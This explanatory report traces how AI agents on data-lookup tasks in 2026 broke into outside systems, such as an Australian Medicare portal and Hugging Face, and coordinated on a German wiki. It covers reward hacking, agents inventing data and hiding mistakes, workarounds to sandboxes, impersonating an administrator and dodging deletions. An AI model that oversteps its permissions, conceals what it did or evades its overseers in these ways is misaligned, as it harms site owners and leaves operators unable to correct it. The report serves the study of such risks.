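# Loss of control over networked AI systems: how a fault could spread from data-retrieval tasks to critical infrastructure

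## The claim, its five links and the terms it needs

Loss of control over networked AI systems is a feared kind of accident in which AI agents act together outside what their operators authorised, and the operators fail to stop them in time. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Critical infrastructure means power, water, transport, health care, payments and other systems whose failure endangers many people or the economy. In the version of the accident that concerns critical infrastructure, a company gives agents the routine task of fetching facts from the web, and nobody orders an attack. Some of the agents go beyond the task, others pick up the same behaviour, and the group gets into computers that belong to other people, including one that a power grid or a payment network depends on.

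Events in 2026 made this a practical concern. Agents on ordinary lookup tasks entered a Medicare portal, other agents traded answers on a disused German-language wiki, and in July agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was warning that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more measured. He noted that such events had so far stayed in cyberspace, though he thought they could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

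Investigators have documented AI agents that overstepped their tasks, coordinated and entered outside systems. The evidence for the later steps of the pathway (damage to physical equipment and failures that spread from one service to the next) comes from human intruders and ordinary technical faults. No known case includes every step, so any estimate for the whole pathway is an extrapolation.

### How an agent works, and what limits it

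A chatbot only answers, but an agent can also act. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes agents as AI tools with the power to take action on their own. According to *Топ-5 киберугроз* ("Top 5 cyber threats"), in the Russian magazine Эксперт, an agent differs from a plain language model in two ways. It chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set, and it has access to resources, which can include passwords, programs and the internet.

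An operator writes a goal, such as finding how many hospital beds each county in a state had last year, and the model then works in a loop. It produces text that names an action, such as a search query. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model processes all of the text and produces the next action, repeating this until it gives an answer or runs out of time.

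When a page refuses access, the model receives the refusal as text, like any other result in this loop. It then produces whatever action its training makes likely, which may be to report the failure or to try another way in. Material written by strangers also appears in the same text as the operator's goal, so the agent may follow an instruction that someone has planted in a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

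Operators restrict agents with sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach and change. A permission is what a system's owner has authorised the agent to do. Most problems start because sandboxes often let agents do things that nobody authorised. For example, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives as its best guess that the agents on the wiki should have been able to read the internet but not write to it, and that they found a way to write anyway.

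Credentials widen the gap. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system, and most systems check the credential but not why someone is using it. Such a system treats an agent that found a valid key by accident the same as an authorised user.

Training is part of the reason an agent on a lookup task would look for a gap. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and the training process makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on the outcome. If the checker cannot tell an answer the agent worked out from one it copied, both get the same score and training strengthens both habits. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and it isn't rare. Эксперт reports that METR, a nonprofit that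 tests AI models, re-examined the apparent successes on its longest tasks and found that at least 16% were cheating. That figure comes from hard tests and may not apply to everyday work.

Training can also give an AI system a goal slightly different from the intended one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

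### What counts as loss of control

Experts have no agreed definition, and the choice among the candidates decides whether 2026 contained many losses of control or none.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The word "potentially" makes this definition fairly inclusive, since an event can count before any catastrophe has happened. Bengio and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 they judged that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that such a scenario would need. The Hugging Face intrusion, which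 lasted roughly two and a half days, makes that judgement look dated, although it came nowhere near meeting their definition.

A more elaborate answer came in November 2025 from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in what it calls a playbook for loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They plotted these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Three degrees came out of the exercise:

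- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on after people pull the systems offline.
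- Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is a loss of about $1.4 billion. This figure adjusts for inflation the $1 billion loss at which the US Department of Homeland Security classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event in 2011. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the Bounded range, four in the Strict range and none below the line. Stix and colleagues infer that Deviation does not count as loss of control. Their inference describes how writers have used the term. Because writers tend to pick dramatic examples, it is a weaker guide to which events deserve an alarm.

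By this measure, most of the 2026 incidents were mild. Among those that Hindustan Times lists, information was taken from Hugging Face, an agent downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records, and real systems installed a malicious software package. None of this appears to have caused anything close to $1.4 billion of damage. This rating is an inference, since Stix and colleagues wrote before these events and nobody seems to have published a full costing. They also used one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so a low-cost event that goes unnoticed for days scores as mild on both. In July, for example, agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between the 11th and the 13th, but OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on the 19th. Russell calls the episode a "significant" loss of control because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own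 computing infrastructure.

The events of 2026 did little damage but were fairly serious as warnings. The scale of warning signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Level 3 means multiple incidents in real use with consistent patterns, and the criteria for level 4 include evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. Эксперт reports that METR examined 44 cases in which an agent did something its user did not want, and that in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and hid the fact. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens, but together with the intrusions they would put 2026 at about level 3 or 4.

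Raw counts of reported incidents are less useful because they rise with press attention as well as with the number of actual incidents. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. At that rate, most of the incidents are presumably minor.

A middle definition of loss of control works best for tracing a fault from one system to the next. Under this definition, AI systems act outside what the responsible people authorised, and those people cannot promptly correct or stop them. The definition sets no dollar threshold, but it does depend on how quickly people can intervene. The July intrusion meets it, but an agent's unauthorised purchase does not if the user notices and cancels the order. Control can also be lost without anything breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors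 Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety-engineering method in which control is lost once a system leaves its safety limits, which can happen while every component behaves as intended. The paper's analysis does not yet extend to systems with several AI agents, which this pathway involves.

### The five links

The pathway from a lookup task to a blackout divides into five links.

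1. Overstepping. An agent does something beyond what its task and permissions cover. This leads to spread if other agents can see what it did, through a shared website or file store, and act on it. It can also happen without any contact, when many copies of one model meet the same obstacle and arrive at the same response.
2. Spread. Other agents take up the error, the instruction or the workaround, or they begin to coordinate. The researchers at collusion.wiki found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledged a "wiki incident" once the case was public, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, in *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*. For spread to lead to entry, at least one agent has to find a weakness or a credential that works on someone else's system, and something in the task has to make that system worth entering.
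3. Entry. Agents get into a computer system that belongs to an outside organisation, as they did at Hugging Face. To go further, that system needs a connection to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals, or to a service on which such equipment depends. Most websites have no such connection.
4. Reach. Agents can now change or disable the equipment or the service. Whether the trouble stays local depends on how much other systems rely on the affected part, and on whether backups and manual operation take over in time.
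5. Cascade. Each broken part overloads or disables others that depended on it.

Real events need not follow the list in order. A single capable agent could enter an outside system without help from others. More important, an organisation that installs an agent inside a utility has already given it the access that entry and reach would otherwise require. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to how US critical infrastructure works, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger depends heavily on how critical the surrounding system is, what the agent can reach, and what its owners have authorised it to do.

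Some arithmetic shows why people can look at the same five links and come away either calm or alarmed. Let p₁ be the chance that one run of an agent oversteps, and let p₂ to p₅ be the chance that each later link follows once the one before it has happened. The chance of the whole chain is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each of the five probabilities were one in ten, an invented value, the chance of a full chain in a single run would be only one in 100,000, but a million runs would produce ten full chains on average. Neither figure is a forecast. Nobody has measured p₄ or p₅ for AI agents, and runs are not independent, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways and an operator who catches one failure can fix it for all of them.

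That last possibility is the main reason the chain need not complete, since detection and shutdown can break it at any link. Agent activity on the wiki plummeted a day after OpenAI employees found out about it, and collusion.wiki gives an intervention by the company as the likely explanation. But people may not notice a loss of control in time. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Somani and colleagues add that developers have no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources first.

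### Three origins of a fault

The first overstep can come from an error, from an outsider's planted instruction, or from the agent's own pursuit of its goal.

An error can be as simple as leaving a test connected to the internet, as Anthropic mistakenly did in one of four incidents it disclosed between July and September. Its model Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Someone who plants an instruction does intend harm, though perhaps only to the one agent that reads it. Once other agents pass the instruction along, the effects may go well beyond what that person planned. The Hugging Face incident is the leading example of goal pursuit. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the security test.

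The origin matters because the remedies differ. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automated circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and a graduated series of stronger measures for the adversarial kind. A circuit breaker suits a fault that does nothing to avoid it, but an agent pursuing a goal may try to get around it. Better training would not remove the need for either remedy. Stix and colleagues point out that pure malfunctions might still occur even if developers learned how to give AI systems the right goals. Tight permissions help against all three origins because they limit what an agent can do, regardless of why it does it.

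The origin of a fault can be hard to establish, even for the developer. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist prompt injection, but it is not certain.

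## How one agent goes from looking up data to entering a system it was not given

The agents that entered the Medicare portal and probed American websites in 2026 were doing research tasks. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a report from the research lab Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents turned to hacking after ordinary ways of fetching data failed.

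### From a question to a workaround

The path begins with a task that specifies what to find but not the limits on how to find it. For example, one question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of search questions that Google released for testing agents, asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. It directs the agent to a US Department of Education website and a school year, but does not specify how many requests the agent may make or what to do if the site blocks it. Without those instructions, an agent does whatever its training made likely, while a human research assistant would be guided by common sense and some fear of getting into trouble.

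Then the normal route fails. The site may return an error because a page has moved or the request was badly formed, in which case trying again is the right response. Or it may refuse access because it blocks automated traffic or the material is private. The agent may have only a few words or a numeric code to distinguish an error from a refusal.

The agent then tries another method. In the earliest clear case Cable and colleagues found, on 6 March 2026, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then went through an outside service, and finally used a much more elaborate workaround. It is hard to say at what point in such a sequence research becomes evasion.

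The same drift occurred on a larger scale at the Department of Education's site. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site on 17 June, apparently to answer the DeepSearchQA question. They often tried number codes to learn which school year each one stood for, as a person might do with a badly documented database. At one point they sent requests with odd values for 40 seconds, then made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters. The researchers could not tell what the odd values were for because they did not have the agents' reasoning.

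### Reward hacking

An agent could report that a site refused it. It may not do so, partly because of how developers score attempts in training.

Suppose a checker gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that stops at a refusal and reports it scores 0. An agent that tries another route, with a chance q of finding the answer, scores q on average. Training therefore favours the second habit whenever q is above zero. The developer can push back by giving partial credit h for an honest report of failure, or by deducting a penalty c for overstepping, which the checker notices with chance d. Carrying on then scores better only if

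q − d × c > h.

With invented values of 0.3 for q, 0.1 for h and 1 for c, carrying on scores −0.2 on average if the checker notices half of all oversteps. Stopping scores 0.1, so training favours stopping. If the checker looks only at the final answer, d is zero and carrying on scores 0.3 however large the penalty, so training favours carrying on. Raising h, the credit for stopping, would help, but raising it too far would train the agent to give up on hard questions it could have answered properly.

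Training can have this effect even if the model does not work any of this out, and OpenAI found signs of it in its own records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some of them received positive rewards afterwards. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied the answer and got its reward. This is reward hacking, because the agent was rewarded for a skill it had not used.

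It is less certain whether training of this kind led to the lookup intrusions. Cable and colleagues see a progression from simple lookups in November 2025 to workarounds in March and attempts to breach security in May and June. They consider this consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but it does not prove that they did. The November evidence is weak, and harder questions or newer models could produce a similar pattern.

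The same scoring can also favour making things up. On 15 May, an OpenAI model that had been asked for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use an online service) and used them without authorisation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* adds that one key worked but did not yield the figures. The model then invented figures and presented them as data from the source it had been unable to read. OpenAI cautions that its incident reports describe individual cases, not how often such incidents happen.

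Developers can also train models to admit their limits, or ask for clarification, when a task is impossibly large or underspecified. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, with results the company called imperfect. The Medicare intrusion involved an experimental model without the full safeguards of a released product, so it is not a fair test of that work.

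### Why read-only access can still change things

Operators often try to limit the harm an agent can do by letting it read the web but not write to it, as OpenAI apparently did with the agents on the German wiki. However, loading a page can also change data on a site, because the browser sends a request to a server and a program there determines what the request does. Web standards reserve some kinds of request for fetching data and others for submitting it, but nothing forces site owners to follow them.

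On some sites, opening an unsubscribe link from an email is enough to change a database. A filter that allows only fetching requests will let this one through, because the filter checks the type of request, not its effect on the server.

A security flaw in a website widens this gap. If the flaw lets a query make a reporting page run instructions, an agent that can send queries to that page can do much more than read data.

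### The Medicare portal, 18 June 2026

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, published aggregate figures on health care and subsidised medicines through an old website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's statement that it asked the model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics.

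The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then turned to the Medicare portal when it failed to get what it was looking for. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (December 2026) describes this sequence in its report on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government had tabled in parliament. The article puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

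Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent was clearly being refused access and found a way around the blocks, Cyprus Mail reports. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Services Australia also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, a point still under investigation in September, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. The government found no evidence of access to personal data or of a wider compromise of the agency's network. It has since switched off the portal.

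OpenAI has given two accounts that do not quite match. The first is an email it sent to Services Australia on 10 September, nearly three months after the event. OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to the team, the model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file". The team had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or set up lasting access.

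The second account is OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. According to IT-Online's report of it, the model ran commands, looked through source code, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials. The retrieval of credentials contradicts the email. Further review between the two dates may explain the change, though that is a guess. An agent can use a credential to get from a statistics website into a more important system, but neither OpenAI nor the government has reported that this agent did so.

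Both sides agree that there is no evidence of access to patient records. Defence Minister Richard Marles went further, saying that the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. Patients were safe because Services Australia had kept such records off that server. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent would have avoided them if they had been there.

### What agents tried on other sites

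No other lookup case from 2026 is known to have gone as far. The table below draws on the two reports by Cable and colleagues, except for the counts of probes at the first two sites, which come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

| Site and date | Data sought | What the agents attempted | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, 25–26 May | A photograph | 7 probes for security weaknesses | No sign of success | Not directly established |
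| Data USA, a portal for US public data, 28 May | Education data | 12 probes | No sign of success | Linked to a group of agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records, 1905–1911 | 13 attack attempts among 899 requests | Apparently failed | Similar tactics, no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | School statistics | More than 200,000 requests and a crude hacking attempt | Failed | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
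| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Medicines data | Probes, which a firewall blocked | Agents got a public file by another route | Linked to the same group as Data USA |

The attempts on the Australian institute, listed in the table, came after the Medicare break-in, so more than one run was probably working on similar questions.

Some agents got data without attacking anything. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that they reached Census Bureau data with developer credentials they had found online. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026) that agents also reused exposed keys to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The Census data were public, and an exposed key works without any security control failing, but the agents did not have permission. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S.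 government website data* reports that OpenAI's models read only public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and used no credentials.

The evidence for these reassuring results has a gap, because Cable and colleagues worked from the public logs of a web-scanning service that the agents had used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to register an account there, which would have let them keep their scans private. A successful attack could therefore be missing from the logs. The Department of Education provided a second check in its own case by reviewing its systems, and it found no impact.

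How often an agent oversteps on a lookup task is unknown. Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review spanned "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company has told dozens of organisations that its models may have affected their websites. Serious oversteps therefore look rare per run, but most runs probably never meet a refusal. The rate among those that do would better show how agents behave when a site blocks them.

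Models from more than one company have behaved this way. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, with no confirmed success. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), however, reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. Anthropic could not speak for what its customers had done with its models.

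### An incomplete instruction or a disregarded refusal

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer built to win simulated wars tries to launch real missiles because its goal doesn't distinguish the simulation from reality. On one reading, the Medicare agent had the same problem. Its goal was to find a number, nobody had told it which methods were off limits, and breaking into the portal was one way to get the number. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, similarly told Scientific American that the Hugging Face intrusion showed "the problem of misspecified goals".

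OpenAI's description of the Medicare case fits this reading. The company says the model was still looking for the original information when it went through the portal's source code. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee that the models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to". That is true, but it is a weaker admission than the company's statement of 28 September, which used the word "authorised". If an operator gives no instructions about a website, that does not authorise anyone to enter its non-public areas.

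The problem with the WarGames reading is that the agent received more information as it worked. Its instructions may not have mentioned the portal, but if the portal returned a message that access was forbidden, the agent then had the limit its instructions lacked. On Albanese's reading, the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", meaning that it registered the refusal and continued anyway.

Repeated attempts alone don't prove the second reading, because a download program that retries a broken connection also keeps going. Concealment would be better evidence, because an agent that hides what it did represents it in some way as something the user would object to. OpenAI found concealment in the training of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents wrote summaries of their work for their own later use, and some of these contained instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. One agent that had failed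 to find historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that 2.15% of monitored summaries showed this kind of behaviour, compared with 0.27% in the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. This makes the second reading more plausible for lookup agents in general, but it isn't evidence about the Medicare run. Training could also reinforce hiding as a habit that happens to score well.

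Four kinds of evidence would help to decide between the readings:

- The full instructions. If they told the agent to use only public pages, the goal was not incomplete in the relevant way.
- The portal's exact replies. Albanese describes refusals, while OpenAI says only that the model "had difficulty" getting the information, which could also mean ordinary errors.
- The text the model produced between a block and its next action. A note that the page is broken supports the first reading, and a note that access is forbidden, followed by another attempt, supports the second.
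- Reruns of the same model on the same question with an explicit instruction to stop at a refusal. If the intrusions disappear, the missing instruction was probably the main cause.

Outsiders have seen evidence of the third kind for the Hugging Face intrusion. In July, the Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* noted that OpenAI had not released the evidence that would show whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong. By late August, METR (2026) had obtained about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. Nothing comparable appears to be public for the Medicare run, and the available accounts describe only actions. OpenAI did offer Services Australia "supporting evidence", so the government may know more than it has published. Even a full transcript might not show whether a model "knew" it was doing wrong, because its written reasoning does not always reflect what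 produced its behaviour.

For now, the WarGames reading explains well why the agent kept looking, but not why a refusal failed to stop it, if the replies were as clear as Albanese says. The remedy depends on the cause. If the missing instruction was the cause, adding a sentence that tells agents to stop and report when a site refuses them would be an easy way to prevent many such cases. If the agent disregarded a limit it had recognized, another written limit would do little, and the operator would need barriers that work regardless of what the agent does.

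OpenAI now blocks live internet access in these research environments and serves stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Medicare activity. Stored copies work under either reading because there is no live server to enter. They are much less useful for agents the public uses to book flights or check today's prices, which require the live web.

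## How separate search agents came to work together on public websites

An operator that runs many copies of a model on similar lookup tasks usually wants each copy to work alone, because shared answers spoil the results and a workaround that one copy finds does less damage if the others don't learn of it. An unsanctioned channel is a place where agents exchange messages even though their operator meant to isolate them. The best-documented example on the public web is DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents traded answers in May and June 2026.

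Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, the researchers behind collusion.wiki, found the posts while searching the web for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. They published their findings on 4 September.

### A timed task with repeated questions

The agents' task usually consisted of five questions. In one example at collusion.wiki, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first. It then had 43 and a half minutes of downtime, when it could search the web and run experiments but did not know the next question. The later questions had very short time limits, such as 65 seconds. The researchers suggest that the designers may have wanted agents to use the downtime to gather data they might need. For example, after a first question about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, an agent might prepare for other years or countries.

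Sharing helped agents under this design because many of them received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save a later agent all of the work. An agent that learned a question early could also work on it during the downtime instead of for only 65 seconds. If every agent had received different questions, a message board would have been useful only for general tips.

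The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or of an evaluation.

### Six weeks of posts

The agents supposedly had read-only access, but on 11 May they first tried to edit a public wiki. Their first successful posts on DSEWiki, a different site, followed on 24 May. DSEWiki is about 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents' early posts there were lists of links useful for their tasks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up.

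On 16 June the activity surged, and agents began to write to each other directly. They made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked for answers, pooled their results and shared predictions of which questions might come next. Some stored compressed parts of a US dataset on colleges and universities across several wiki pages. Others posted ways around the sandbox. On 20 June an agent described one of these, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. Agents also tried to find out when their runs would be shut down.

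For about five days, the administrator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created roughly 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. At those rates, the backlog would have grown by about 1,500 pages. The administrator deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June, one agent posted a notice about this and pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. Agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times. Some agents posed as an administrator by using an account with an almost identical name, according to the news agency report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* from dpa-AFX.

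An agent that relies on a page may simply rewrite it if it finds the page missing. The "ZZZ" notice and the impersonation are more worrying, because the agents were working around a person who was visibly trying to stop them.

Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters first opened the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped on 22 June. The agents made a last burst of edits, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI intervened in June, its fix apparently did not cover every run.

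### What the researchers could not see

Strong evidence linked these agents to OpenAI, which later confirmed that they were its own. About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 agent edits on DSEWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models. (The total of about 18,000 posts includes other sites.) The tool that ChatGPT uses to open web pages had also usually requested the edited page within minutes of the edit. The number of agents is less clear. The researchers counted over 3,700 names, but agents chose their own, so one agent could have used several.

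The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not the models' reasoning or OpenAI's full logs, which would show each agent's instructions, other actions and score. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many correct answers came from the wiki, or whether the agents' reasoning mentioned that posting was off limits. The public record is also incomplete, because DSEWiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, and a few deleted pages on the sites involved can't be recovered.

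The number of posts is a poor measure of how much the agents helped each other. *Colosseum* (2026) tested language models on a joint task, with a secret channel open between some of them. It measured collusion by regret, which is how far the group's result fell short of the best that full cooperation could have achieved. Most models tended to collude once they had the channel. But agents often wrote plans to collude and then did not carry them out, with little effect on the joint task. Some exchanges on DSEWiki could also have been plans that agents did not carry out, and even the report of success after 14 minutes was only an agent's claim.

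### More sites, and OpenAI's response

Other volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported a count of 12 or more. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July, leaving links for each other. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, many of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times, and their requests left another person's access key in a public log.

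The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its own systems and found unapproved edits, almost all of them in test areas that general readers do not see, and some failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool (*OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). Agents that were probably OpenAI's also wrote notes about their tasks in that tool, but the Foundation found no sign that other agents used the notes to coordinate. So for agents to work together through a public page, some must be able to write to it, and others must find it and have a reason to use it.

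OpenAI has also described cases of its own. In April 2026, it told a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files. When the agents had trouble passing files to each other, one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI had approved the teamwork, but not sharing files over the public internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, but the DSEWiki researchers believe that this was a separate group.

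OpenAI first said that it could not respond to a report it had not been able to review. A day after the report was published, the company acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a statement and said that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the full statement. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September the company published a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases.

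Whether this was a security incident is disputed. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that some of the activity amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*. The label matters in the European Union because the AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not give the date, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

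*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. About two and a half weeks passed between the last June edits and the attack, so outside pressure might have had time to work. But some OpenAI employees already knew about the wiki in June and the attack still happened, so public disclosure would have had to achieve more than their knowledge did.

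DSEWiki's operator has dealt with the problem on that site. Editing has required a password since early September, according to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, from the German site ifun.de.

### Why copies of one model end up in the same place

The agents needed a site that all of them could reach and write to. The web has many such sites, including old wikis and text-sharing pages. An operator that blocks the well-known ones will probably miss some obscure ones.

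They also had to pick the same site without discussing it. Similarly, two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other will often both go to its most famous landmark. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a place a focal point, and noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* applies the idea to the wiki.

Copies of one model are more likely than strangers to choose the same site without communicating, because the same training gives them the same tendencies. If two agents choose independently, and each picks site i with probability pᵢ, the chance that they pick the same site is p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and so on. If the model were equally likely to pick any of 1,000 sites, that chance would be 0.1%. If it picked one favourite site 30% of the time, the chance would be at least 9%, and about 300 out of 1,000 agents would arrive at that site without any contact. These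 numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest shared preference can lead many agents to the same site.

The way the researchers found DSEWiki supports this explanation. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of site such agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was the one that DSEWiki's software appears to derive from. Kimi K3 had presumably never seen OpenAI's tasks, so what models commonly learn about the web was enough for it to suggest the right kind of site. But the researchers' questions were quite leading, and an agent in the middle of a task would have had to think of them itself.

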